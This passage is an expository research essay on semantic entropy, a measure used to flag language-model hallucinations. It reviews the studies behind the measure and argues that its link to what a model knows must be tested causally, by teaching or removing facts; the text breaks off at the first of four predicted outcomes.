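# Testing whether semantic entropy tracks what a language model knows by changing what it knows

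## What is semantic entropy, and what is it said to measure?

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution, so its answers can differ between runs. Semantic entropy is zero if ten answers all name Paris in different words, and at or near the maximum for ten answers if each names a different city.

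Researchers mostly use semantic entropy to flag answers that are likely to be false. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", meaning they produce fluent statements that have no basis, and readers can't tell this from the wording. Semantic entropy has some success at detecting these statements, and researchers who use it often explain that success in terms of knowledge. According to this explanation, called the uncertainty interpretation, semantic entropy is high because the model does not know the answer and low because it does. This is a causal claim, so the direct way to test it is to teach a model a fact, or remove one, and see whether semantic entropy changes. A clear test requires careful definitions of both semantic entropy and "know".

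### From sampled answers to one number

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when every outcome is equally likely. Earlier researchers applied it to the strings of words that a model might produce. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) objected that this treats different wordings of the same answer as different outcomes. A model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" has high entropy over strings, but it isn't uncertain about the capital. They proposed measuring entropy over meanings instead.

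1. Put the same question to the model several times with the same prompt, so that only the random seed changes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 (temperature governs how far sampling strays from the likeliest tokens).
2. Group the answers by two-way entailment. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it does.
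3. Add up the probabilities of the answers inside each group.
4. Take the entropy of the group probabilities.

In symbols, for a question x and groups of answers c:

SE(x) = − Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x)

The sum runs over the groups, and P(c|x) is itself a sum: the total probability of all the answers that express meaning c.

The second step contains most of the novelty and much of the risk, because a separate model has to judge which answers mean the same. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small classifier that labels one sentence as entailing another, contradicting it or neither. They checked 300 generations by hand and found its groupings right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Farquhar and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5 as the judge for sentence-length answers, but it still makes mistakes. In one example,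 a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" on some runs and "1 October 1998" on others. The judge put these in separate groups, which raised the entropy even though the answers do not disagree. Semantic entropy therefore always depends on the model that groups the answers as well as the one that produces them.

The third step has two versions. The likelihood-weighted version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long answers come out less probable whatever they assert, because more probabilities are multiplied together. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the log-probability over the tokens, then rescale the group totals so that they sum to 1. They concede that the averaging has little theoretical justification.

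The discrete version ignores token probabilities and sets P(c|x) to the share of samples that fall into group c. It needs only the text of the answers, so Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4, whose output probabilities they could not get at the time. They argue that the discrete version converges on the weighted one with enough samples, though both contain estimation error when there are few. Length averaging makes this convergence only approximate, because the averaged values are no longer the probabilities with which the model produces its answers.

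The weighting has also changed since the first paper. Kuhn and colleagues took a plain average of −log P over the groups, whereas Farquhar and colleagues weighted each group's term by its probability. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from their Oxford research group, OATML, reports that the change gave much better results. Later authors do not always say which version they mean. Two benchmarks for hallucination detectors, *OpenHalDet* (2026) and *HalluScan* (2026), both call the method semantic entropy, but *OpenHalDet* uses the likelihood-weighted version, while *HalluScan* uses the discrete one and divides it by its maximum.

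The discrete version is easy to compute by hand. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put a multiple-choice question five times to a model with half a billion parameters. The correct option was B, and the five answers were D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each. With logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits:

−0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 3 × (0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.529 + 1.393 = 1.92 bits

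Five answers can have an entropy of at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so this model's answers are nearly as scattered as possible. Mudgal's procedure sends a question to a larger model when the entropy exceeds a threshold, here 1.343 bits, and the larger model answered B.

For contrast, take an invented case in which five runs give "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris", "Paris is the capital" and "France's capital is Paris". As strings they all differ and would score the full 2.32 bits. As meanings they form one group with a share of 1, and since log 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0 bits. (Many papers use natural logarithms, so their values come out smaller by a factor of about 0.69.)

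Five runs that all answered D to Mudgal's question would also score 0 bits, even though D is wrong, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. Any connection between semantic entropy and knowledge must come from how language models behave, so it has to be tested empirically.

### Where the claim about knowledge comes from

The idea that varied answers suggest a model doesn't know is older than semantic entropy. In an appendix to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that a model that knows the answer should be confident, so repeated sampling should give a narrow distribution, while an unsure model should make up varied answers. They drew 200 answers per question and estimated the entropy over strings of tokens, without grouping them by meaning. The results on TriviaQA fit the hypothesis reasonably well,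 as their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had lower average entropy on the questions it answered correctly.

Answer entropy did badly on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and did worse as the models grew. Larger models solved harder problems and also solved them in more ways. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that answer entropy is "not a robust measure of whether or not a model knows the answer".

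Grouping by meaning seems to answer this objection only in part. Two programs that do the same job are something like two phrasings of one answer, and a good enough judge would group them together. But one of the sample questions in Kadavath and colleagues' prompts is "Name a celebrated civil rights leader." The right answers differ in meaning, and a model that knows twenty of them may well give more varied answers than a model that knows one. The uncertainty interpretation is plausible only for questions with a single right answer, which is a real restriction, though most tests of factual recall use such questions anyway.

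Kuhn and colleagues then showed that entropy over meanings predicts errors better than entropy over strings. They measured this with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as nearly all later work does. For an uncertainty score, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their paper states this comparison of right and wrong answers backwards, but its numbers follow the usual convention.

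With a 30-billion-parameter model and ten samples per question, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the distinct meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on that dataset, so much of the signal comes from the number of distinct meanings, and the exact probabilities add a little.

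In the main test, the 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues narrowed the target from hallucinations in general to confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets and, under identical instructions, sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a neighbouring one.

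They tested six open models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. Some datasets came with passages that contain the answers, but they withheld these because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. For each question, they sampled one extra answer at a low temperature as the model's best attempt and had GPT-4 judge it against the reference answer.

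Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average was 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's hidden states (the internal activations from which it computes its output). The advantage was steady across model families and sizes, with AUROCs for semantic entropy between 0.78 and 0.81.

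They also applied the discrete version to GPT-4's short biographies of 21 little-known people, which contained 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. It beat the two baselines that they could run. GPT-4 often declined to answer, however, and a model that replies "unknown" on every run has a semantic entropy of zero, just as if it knew the answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the replies contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear". This rule is sensible, but it means that the score for those questions came from the researchers' reading of the words, not from how much the replies varied in meaning.

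The figure of 0.79 applies only to those models and questions. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and got values from 0.752 to 0.884. Scores can be much lower on a very small model. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports that, on a Llama model with one billion parameters, the weighted version scores 0.672 on TriviaQA and 0.498, no better than chance, on open search queries. The choice of version can also affect the score. For this model, the discrete version does better on five of the eight datasets, and the largest gap is on school mathematics problems, 0.611 against 0.543.

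Farquhar and colleagues write that their method detects one class of hallucinations, "those that are caused by a lack of LLM knowledge". They add that the result suggests language models are even better at knowing what they do not know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued. The experiments measured errors, and Farquhar and colleagues inferred the lack of knowledge from the method's success at detecting them.

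Some later papers include the supposed cause of confabulation in its definition. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on a related measure, describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge. If the word means that, then "confabulations come from ignorance" is true by definition and no experiment can test it. The 2024 definition, which counts answers as confabulations if they are wrong and arbitrary, is better for experiments because it describes behaviour and leaves the cause open.

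### The half that the method's authors do not claim

Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception, falsehoods that training has rewarded, or systematic failures of reasoning. In the University of Oxford's press release, *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Their test counted every wrong answer as a target, including consistent ones, so they regard their AUROC as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. That is fair, but they did not label which errors were arbitrary, so we can't tell how far above the bound the true figure lies.

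Consistent errors are common enough to show up in ordinary tests. Phillips and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B had almost exactly zero semantic entropy on a large group of questions, which included both right and wrong answers. Mudgal found that one small model, Gemma 3 1B, had near-zero semantic entropy on all five of his datasets while giving consistent wrong answers.

The uncertainty interpretation is stronger than what the method's developers defend. They hold that high semantic entropy on a wrong answer points to missing knowledge, but not that low semantic entropy points to knowledge. A weaker claim, that low entropy means only that the model has a settled answer, true or false, may well be right. But a settled answer is closer to belief than to knowledge, and the two interpretations predict different results when an experimenter teaches a model something false.

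Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variability in the data (a fair coin stays unpredictable however much one studies it), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information, such as not knowing a fact. Farquhar and colleagues state that they do not distinguish the two. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) offers a rival account, deriving semantic entropy from the theory of classifiers as a measure of aleatoric semantic uncertainty. If that derivation is right, a high value shows that the model's output distribution is wide, but not whether missing knowledge made it wide.

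### What it can mean for a model to know a fact

Researchers use "know" loosely, and an experiment that changes what a model knows needs a stricter definition. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces the most common usage to tests in which a model completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". The model counts as knowing the fact if it writes "Berlin". But the same model may write "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

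A serious test should therefore at least require correct answers across different wordings. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) similarly treats remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" as memorisation, and defines knowledge as information abstracted from the form in which the model encountered it.

In a more demanding sense, a model knows a fact only if it can use it. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model really knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Philosophers have stronger and weaker versions of this requirement. One of the five that Fierro and colleagues adapt to language models requires a believer to believe everything that follows logically from the belief, which no person does. Another covers only relevant consequences and accepts that they hold only probably. An experimenter could test this version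 by changing which team the model believes Messi plays for, then checking what it believes about his league and country of residence. In Fierro and colleagues' survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions, so they are unlikely to agree on one soon.

In the third sense, knowledge is what a model's internal states encode, whether or not it appears in the model's answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge of a fact using pairs of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer. It defines that knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. The scoring method can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, using its hidden states.

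The researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models to each of about 1,700 questions about facts such as spouses and record labels. For internal scoring, they trained a simple classifier on the models' hidden states. This method revealed more knowledge than any external method in all three models, by 40% on average, with a gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The classifier was trained on other questions, so it cannot have learned the tested facts themselves, but it may use cues to plausibility that the model doesn't use when it answers.

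Which of these senses of knowing we use determines what semantic entropy can track. Semantic entropy is computed only from sampled answers, so it can't reflect an answer the model never gives. For example, a model might give a dozen different wrong record labels, producing high entropy, while its hidden states rank the right one first. This is a failure of the uncertainty interpretation if knowing means having the answer internally, but a success if it means answering correctly.

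An experimenter also can't define knowledge by the samples themselves. Kadavath and colleagues use the share of samples that are correct as the ground truth for whether a model knows an answer, which is reasonable for their purpose. In a test of whether semantic entropy follows knowledge, this would be close to circular, because the entropy is calculated from the same samples. If nine samples out of ten agree on the right answer, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.47 bits for any model and any fact. The test needs separate evidence of knowledge from other wordings of the question, consequences of the fact, or the model's internals.

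## Why is predicting correct answers not enough?

Almost all the evidence for the uncertainty interpretation consists of AUROC scores. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of uncertainty measures for language models and how researchers evaluate each. Its entry for semantic entropy is "ranking", which covers scores such as the AUROC. A ranking compares one question with another, whereas the uncertainty interpretation is that a model's answers to a single question vary because it lacks the fact that would settle them. Semantic entropy could be sensitive to every such fact or to none, whether it ranks questions well or badly.

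### A good AUROC without sensitivity to any fact

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half about popular subjects and half about obscure ones. These numbers are invented:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Semantic entropy of each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 popular | 90 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 obscure | 30 | 70 | 1.5 |

Pairing each of the 80 wrong answers with each of the 120 right ones gives 9,600 pairs. In 6,300 of them (70 × 90), the wrong answer is to an obscure question and the right one is to a popular question, so the wrong answer has the higher entropy. The reverse is true in 300 pairs (10 × 30), so the wrong answer has the lower entropy. The other 3,000 pairs are ties, and each counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or 0.81, a little above the average of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported in *Nature*.

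Within either group, however, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Semantic entropy separates the obscure questions from the popular ones and does nothing else.

Now suppose an experimenter teaches this model one obscure fact, the birthplace of a minor poet. Before training, the model gives half the probability to Leeds, which is wrong, and a tenth to each of five other towns, so its entropy is 1.5 (using natural logarithms). After training, it gives half the probability to Hull, which is right, and a tenth to each of five other towns, so its entropy is still 1.5. The model now gets 31 obscure answers right instead of 30, and the AUROC is still 0.81.

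A model that names Hull only half the time may not have really learned the fact, and if training made it answer Hull on every run, the entropy would necessarily be zero. The same table is also consistent with the uncertainty interpretation being true. In that case, the 30 right answers to obscure questions are lucky guesses, the model knows none of the obscure facts, and teaching it one properly would lower the entropy. The AUROC is 0.81 under both explanations, so we can't use it to tell which is correct.

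A subject's popularity is a plausible confounder (a common cause that makes two things correlate without either causing the other). Models see more text about famous subjects, which gives them more facts about those subjects and could also make their answers more uniform for other reasons. The form of the question is another candidate, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains a real example. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's hidden states whether a question's semantic entropy would be high or low. On the biomedical question set BioASQ, the classifier for Llama 2 7B did suspiciously well, even when it used the model's early layers.

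They concluded that the likely reason was that BioASQ contains many yes-no questions. These tend to have low semantic entropy because their answers have few possible meanings, so a classifier could score well just by recognising a yes-no question. Their AUROC was for predicting entropy, not errors, but it shows that something other than knowledge can greatly affect entropy. A model that guesses blindly between yes and no has an entropy of at most 0.69, so it looks more certain than a model that names the right city on seven runs out of ten and three different wrong cities on the others, which has an entropy of 0.94.

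Researchers can control for a known confounder by calculating the AUROC separately for questions of similar popularity and form. In the invented example, this would lower the score from 0.81 to 0.5 and expose the problem. The check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it only works for confounders that someone has thought of and measured.

Comparing models instead of questions has the same weakness. Ou and colleagues found that larger models had lower uncertainty estimates under the methods they tested. This fits the uncertainty interpretation, since larger models generally know more, but models of different sizes also differ in many other ways.

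### A poor AUROC on common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that target common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on these questions for Qwen2 7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. In the analysis that gave 0.58, the average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than the standard deviation of either group (0.089 and 0.142), so the two groups overlap heavily.

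Both averages are also very low, since five answers can have an entropy of up to 1.61. Cho and colleagues explain that models learn common misconceptions from human text and then generate them with confidence. I expect the sampling settings also contribute, because Cho and colleagues drew five answers at a temperature of 0.7 and left out the least likely tokens, which gives less varied answers than the ten samples at a temperature of 1 in the *Nature* paper.

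The choice of questions affects how well semantic entropy and other measures predict correct answers. When Cho and colleagues used Qwen2 7B's own judgement of whether an answer was true, they got an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets but 0.48 on TruthfulQA.

This isn't decisive evidence against the uncertainty interpretation, as another invented example shows. Suppose a model has firmly learned 50 truths and 50 misconceptions, and its semantic entropy is zero on all 100 questions, so the AUROC is 0.5. Removing any one of these beliefs could still raise the entropy on that question to 1.5, and restoring it could bring the entropy back to zero. Semantic entropy would then perfectly track what the model has learned, even though it would be useless for telling truths from falsehoods.

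TruthfulQA does count against half of the interpretation, the claim that low entropy means the model knows the answer, but the method's developers never defended that claim. It does not count against the weaker claim that low entropy means the model has a settled answer, or the claim that missing knowledge causes high entropy.

Cho and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy "detects uncertainty, not incorrectness". Their data support the claim that it doesn't detect incorrectness. But the claim that it detects uncertainty is the uncertainty interpretation itself, or at least the weaker version of it. An AUROC on misconceptions can't establish that claim, for the same reason that it can't refute it.

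### What it takes to measure something

A barometer predicts rain, but what it measures is air pressure. Turning on a garden sprinkler doesn't move the needle, however wet the garden gets. The psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, built this kind of distinction into their definition of a valid test. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if two conditions hold:

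1. The attribute exists.
2. Variation in the attribute causes variation in the test's results.

Correlation is not part of the definition. They argue that validation research should study how the attribute affects the score, rather than how it relates to other attributes. In the example of popular and obscure questions, obscurity corresponds to air pressure. Obscure questions have more errors and higher entropy, but we still don't know whether the model's knowledge of a particular fact affects the entropy.

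The condition about existence is not trivial, because semantic entropy might validly measure knowledge in one sense of the word but not in another.

Many theorists of testing reject this account and hold that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. The dispute matters little for semantic entropy because the interpretation at issue is itself causal. Someone who only wants to flag doubtful answers doesn't need the causal claim, as long as the AUROC was measured on similar questions with the same model. The claim matters to someone who wants to use semantic entropy to check that a model has forgotten a dangerous fact, or to find out which facts it still needs to learn.

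*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, an earlier article by Borsboom and his co-authors, warns against a closely related mistake. It argues that a psychological test may measure differences between people even if the same causal relation doesn't hold within any one person. An AUROC has a similar limitation because it measures differences between questions, and the same relation may not hold within any one question. Unlike psychologists studying people, experimenters can copy a language model exactly, change one copy and ask both the same question.

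The difference between the two comparisons is easy to write down. Let SE(x; θ) be the semantic entropy of question x in a model with weights θ, the numbers that training adjusts. An AUROC compares different questions in one model:

SE(x₁; θ) against SE(x₂; θ)

The uncertainty interpretation is about one question in two versions of a model:

SE(x; θ without the fact) against SE(x; θ with the fact)

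The simplest prediction is that semantic entropy on a given question is higher when the model doesn't know the answer than when it does. Showing that entropy predicts correct answers across different questions can't establish this, however many such results there are, unless we assume that the questions differ only in whether the model knows the answer.

#### Intervening on knowledge

Philosophers have worked out what kind of change counts as a fair test. Manipulability theories of causation start from the idea that changing a cause is a way to change its effect. Some versions relied on the free action of a human agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains why this is inadequate and presents intervention as a better basis. In James Woodward's version, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

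A change to X counts as an intervention only if it fixes the value of X regardless of what normally determines it, does not affect Y except through X, and does not coincide with another cause of Y. Woodward (2015) defends this account as a contribution to methodology rather than metaphysics, and an experimenter can use it as a list of ways a test can go wrong.

Fine-tuning a model on the poet's birthplace, for instance, can change its answers without changing whether it knows that fact. The training might make all the model's answers more uniform. It might also repeat "Hull" so often that the model gives Hull as the birthplace of every poet. In both cases the entropy on the target question would fall, and a careless experimenter would attribute the drop to new knowledge. Sham training, which has the same form and length but leaves out the target fact, would help to reveal the first problem,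 and questions about other poets would reveal the second.

#### A precedent from the study of hidden states

A similar argument has already come up in research on the internals of language models. Researchers often train a classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's hidden states, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Amnesic Probing* that a probe's success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

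"Amnesic Probing: Behavioral Explanation with Amnesic Counterfactuals" proposed removing a property from a model's hidden states and measuring how much worse the model becomes at its task. The method finds a direction in the hidden states that a simple classifier, called a probe, can use to read the property, deletes that direction, and repeats until probes of that kind fail. In BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's word predictions depended on it.

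The parallel with semantic entropy isn't exact. Elazar and colleagues removed a general property, like part of speech, and watched the model's predictions, whereas a test of the uncertainty interpretation would remove a single fact and watch the entropy. Their result shows that good prediction doesn't guarantee causal importance inside a language model, and that researchers can discover this by removing information. It doesn't suggest that semantic entropy would fail a test of the uncertainty interpretation.

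### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Changing what a prompt contains is much easier than changing what a model knows, and prompt experiments go beyond correlation but fall short of a full causal test. In the most relevant one, a side experiment, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the TriviaQA passages that researchers normally withhold, which contain the answers, and asked the same questions again.

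Adding passages to the questions raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The experiment was meant to check a classifier that predicts semantic entropy from hidden states. The classifier's predictions fell too, although its training included no questions with passages. The drop in semantic entropy matters more for the uncertainty interpretation. Because the questions are the same in both conditions, neither the popularity of the subject nor the form of the question can explain that drop.

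It is good evidence that semantic entropy responds to information. But the comparison doesn't include a passage of similar length without the answer. A passage about the right subject might narrow the range of answers just by supplying a few names to repeat. The averages also don't show whether entropy fell mainly on the questions that the model got right only with the passage. The model still got at least 22% of the questions wrong with the passage, and if entropy fell just as far on those, the passage made its answers more consistent without making it better informed.

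*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) uses a design that would deal with some of this. Dixon argues that a good measure should change when the information changes and stay the same when only the wording does. His experiments therefore include paraphrases, reordered evidence and irrelevant additions, which should leave the measure unchanged, as well as omissions and contradictions, which should change it. In the controlled part of the study, the correct probabilities follow from a known formula, so he can also check whether the measure changes by the right amount.

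Dixon reports that his measure was largely stable under paraphrase and responded appropriately to altered evidence, though the order of the evidence still made a difference. He took the probabilities that a model gave to a fixed set of phrases and converted them into probabilities for a few predefined states, such as whether a market record indicates an appetite for risk, so his measure was not semantic entropy. His contradiction test was also small, with 12 scenarios for each of two models. Semantic entropy can still be held to his standard, which requires both stability under paraphrase and an appropriate response to altered evidence, because a measure that falls after any extra text would pass the test of Kossen and colleagues but fail Dixon's.

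All of these experiments leave the weights unchanged. In the notation above, experiments that add a passage compare SE(x; θ) with SE(x plus passage; θ). Only the input differs, and the model retains nothing from the passage once it is removed. Ou and colleagues' survey likewise separates uncertainty that comes from the input from uncertainty that comes from the model's parameters. Both affect the next-token probabilities that semantic entropy depends on, so a semantic entropy value alone doesn't show which of them has changed.

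A model may also treat a statement in its prompt quite differently from something it has learned. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false statements in Qwen3 8B's system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). They counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the statement without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. When it went along with a false statement, it almost always mentioned where the statement came from.

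They also used a technique that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false statement than when it didn't. A model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 synthetic documents about one false fact no longer showed this reaction to that fact. The comparison is somewhat indirect, because they had to take the original model's readings on text written by a different model, but the result agrees with the models' behaviour.

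Sutradhar and Roger did not measure semantic entropy, but it could be low simply because a model obeys its prompt. The model could repeat a false statement from the prompt on all ten runs, giving a semantic entropy of zero, even while its activations represent the statement as false and its answers attribute it to the prompt.

True passages like those in TriviaQA raise a different problem because the model can copy the answer from them. But it has to recall a fact stored in its weights, and it may do so with one wording of a question and fail with another. So even if teaching a model a fact also lowers its semantic entropy, the drop from 1.84 to 0.50 is a poor guide to the size of that effect.

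## What should happen to semantic entropy when a fact is added or removed?

Before changing what a model knows, an experimenter must work out how semantic entropy should respond. The answer depends on how strong a claim we make about the measure. On the strong reading, called the uncertainty interpretation, semantic entropy measures missing knowledge. On the weak reading, it measures only how widely a model's answers spread under one fixed set of weights, whatever the cause.

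Both readings have supporters. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. *Position* (2026) argues that most uncertainty measures for language models are just ways of clustering answers, and that these measures capture internal consistency.

### Two readings of one number

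Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper that derives semantic entropy from the theory of classifiers, give the weak reading an exact form. They start from one model with weights w, then consider other possible weights w̃, each counted according to how probable it is given the training data. The model's total uncertainty about question x is then the sum of two terms:

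H(p(c|x,w)) + E[KL(p(c|x,w) ‖ p(c|x,w̃))]

The first term is semantic entropy, which Aichberger and colleagues class as aleatoric. The second term is epistemic and is the average over w̃ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose a model gives Leeds as a minor poet's birthplace on every run, but other models that fit the same training data would each give a different town. The semantic entropy is zero and the second term is very large. The training data don't determine where the poet was born, and no number of samples from the one model would reveal this.

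Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, found many cases like this in computer programs. They drew six programs per problem from each of two models and looked at the easy problems on which at least three programs were wrong. At least five of the six had the same wrong behaviour on 49% of these problems for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B. When they took three programs from each model instead, the figure fell to 6%, because the two models rarely made the same mistake.

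They therefore pool the answers of several models and take the entropy of the pool, which equals the models' average semantic entropy plus a term that measures how much the models disagree. This disagreement only roughly approximates the second term above, because models from different companies also differ in their training data.

Other researchers apply the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" differently. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that compares clarifications of an ambiguous question instead of comparing models. The method treats disagreement between clarifications as aleatoric and the entropy that remains under each clarification as epistemic, which reverses the labels used when comparing models. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) proposes an entropy that accounts for meaning, with the aim of isolating epistemic uncertainty.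 *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) assumes that language models capture both kinds of uncertainty and doesn't try to separate them.

These labels depend on what each researcher holds fixed, so choosing a label can't settle the dispute between the readings. We have to find out whether semantic entropy changes when the model's knowledge does.

### The argument that semantic entropy misses ignorance

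Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Energy* that semantic entropy captures only the randomness of generation, not a lack of knowledge. They compare two questions, one on a topic the model saw plenty of training data about and one on a topic it saw very little about. The model answers each question five times. All five answers to each question agree, but the answers to the second are wrong. Semantic entropy is therefore zero for both questions, even though the model doesn't know the answer to the second.

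Ma and colleagues blame the use of probabilities. A language model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The conversion discards the overall level of the scores, so three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get the same probabilities (67%, 24% and 9%) as three with logits of 12, 11 and 10. Ma and colleagues suggest that logits are higher on subjects that the model has trained on well, so their measure, semantic energy, uses the logits directly.

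Semantic energy was tested with two models on TriviaQA and a Chinese set of factual questions. On questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 0.5. Semantic energy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67 on those questions. The logits therefore contain a little information about errors that semantic entropy lacks.

Ma and colleagues also write that nearly half of these unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets. Their results imply error rates of 44%, 25%, 23% and 14% for the four combinations of model and dataset, so "nearly half" applies only to the worst case.

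The argument shows that a model can be ignorant and still have zero semantic entropy. Ignorance could still raise entropy most of the time, so the argument doesn't establish the larger claim that semantic entropy misses ignorance. The example also assumes that the model had little exposure to the second subject. In the experiments, Ma and colleagues measured whether answers were right, not how often the training data mentioned the subject. Five identical wrong answers could just as well come from a misconception repeated thousands of times in the training data.

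Some of the agreement may also be luck. If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, its true entropy is 0.72 bits, but five samples will all give the same answer about a third of the time.

Calling the spread "randomness of generation" is also misleading, because training determines how probable each answer is and the random seed only determines which one comes out on a given run. Semantic entropy is calculated under fixed weights, but teaching the model a fact changes those weights, so semantic entropy can change with learning even on the weak reading.

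Ma and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with their alternative, which is that the standard training objective doesn't require logits to be higher on familiar subjects. The objective depends only on probabilities, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves those unchanged. They attribute the higher logits to side effects of how networks are initialised and regularised.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately by another method, and gives some independent evidence that they contain different information. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the aleatoric estimate had an AUROC of 0.60, the epistemic estimate 0.55, and the two together 0.63. On TriviaQA, adding the epistemic estimate made no significant difference. These effects are small and concern how well the estimates predict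 errors, not how they respond to learning.

### Predictions of the strong reading and its rivals

When a question has one right answer, part of the link between entropy and knowledge follows mathematically. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's distribution. With one right answer, this reduces to −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. They prove that high entropy guarantees a minimum level of epistemic uncertainty. For example, if there are eight possible answers and the entropy is 2 bits, no answer, including the right one, can have a probability above 63%.

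The converse is weaker, because a model with low entropy may consistently give a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues can only show that this is unlikely for a model whose average error is small. Their result is therefore of little use for obscure facts, on which average error is large.

It follows that a model which almost always gives the right answer must have low entropy, whichever reading is correct. A fall in entropy after successful teaching is therefore weak evidence, and a serious test has to look for a pattern. If missing knowledge causes semantic entropy, and "knowledge" includes anything the model has learned, true or false, four predictions follow:

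1. Entropy on a question falls after the model learns the answer.
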